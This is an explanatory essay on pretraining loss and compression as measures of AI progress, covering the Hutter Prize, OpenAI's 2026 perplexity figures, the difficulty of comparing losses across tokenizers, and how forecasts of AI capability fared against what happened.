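Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a replacement for the Turing test in 1999. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people predict well enough to need about one. Guessing the next word can draw on grammar, facts and the logic of an argument, so Mahoney expected a compressor as good as a person to have all three. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. They also noted that what a young child knows about the world is little help in compressing an encyclopedia.

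In 2006 Hutter founded the Hutter Prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. In 2011 Goertzel doubted its value as a measure of progress, and not only because of the worry about tweaking existing programs. He thought moderate gains were easy to game, dramatic gains were extremely hard to achieve, and there might be no feasible steps in between. He compared it to the Loebner Prize, where entrants had also made moderate progress by gaming the test.

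Goertzel was probably right about the prize, which counts the size of the decompression program as part of the file. A model with billions of parameters is larger than the text it would compress, so it can't win. But he was wrong to doubt that there were intermediate steps. They appeared once companies trained predictors on much more text, with no limit on the predictors' size. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing.

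Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The last two columns below convert them, on the usual assumption that the figures are natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss per token | Typical probability given to the correct token | Size of a million compressed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
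| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | 137 kilobytes |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | about 124 kilobytes |

The mathematics model's file is only about 23% smaller than GPT-3.5's, but that difference separates the first ChatGPT from a system that solved open problems. Pachocki emphasizes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He also lists as a weakness of the measure that nobody knows how low the loss can go. It can never reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. Researchers can therefore use the loss to tell which of two base models predicts better, but no particular loss is known to mean AGI.

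Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In the same period, the time horizon in METR's tests rose about 90-fold, from four minutes to about six hours. Most of that gain came from teaching models to reason at length and from other later training, none of which lowers the pretraining loss.

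From early 2026 the loss fell quickly again, about seven times faster than between 2022 and 2025, as METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). This is surprising because standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, suggest a slowdown. Each tenfold increase in computing closes roughly the same fraction of the remaining gap to the floor. If the floor were 0.5 and the fraction 20%, three such increases would lower the loss from 1.0 to 0.90, then 0.82, then 0.76, with a smaller gain each time. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI automating the work.

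Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but considers it possible. He also reports that OpenAI itself says the sample of unseen code is small.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model encodes a phrase as 4 tokens at 1 bit each, and another encodes it as 3 tokens at 1.33 bits each, they compress it equally well, but the second has a loss a third higher. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte of text, which would remove this difference. The loss of Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, 0.819, could be compared directly only because Microsoft used OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

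The measure rests on the same theory as the Hutter Prize, that good prediction requires understanding. But text contains mistakes, and a good predictor has to predict those too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also caution that a low score does not prove accuracy. A company could also lower its loss on a code test by training on more code, which might not improve the model's grasp of medicine or law. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph because, given their training data, their predictions of code would understate what they could do.

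### Forecasts and what happened

If these scales measured steady progress, people who knew them well should have been able to predict the results. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

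Todd's own forecast also missed, although he was more bullish than most. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. The 62-point gap exaggerates his error because scores move fastest in the middle of the range. At 32% the odds of solving a problem are about 1 to 2, and at 94% they are about 16 to 1, so the odds had to double five times. If they doubled every three months, his forecast was about 15 months too slow.

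Trend lines were also hard to test. Starting from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, METR's original seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 5.4 hours six months later, and its revised doubling time predicts 9.8. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is closer to the revised prediction, but the range includes both, so this one result cannot show which trend was right.

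Whether progress sped up depends partly on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found that three showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions. OpenAI's loss record changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026.

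Revenue is a useful check on benchmark scores because a company cannot raise it by training on leaked questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasters underestimated both how much customers would pay for AI and how well it would do on tests, so inflated benchmarks are unlikely to explain the whole surprise. Todd could check these forecasts because each one specified a quantity and a date, but nobody can similarly check Mark Chen's estimate that OpenAI was about 80% of the way to AGI.
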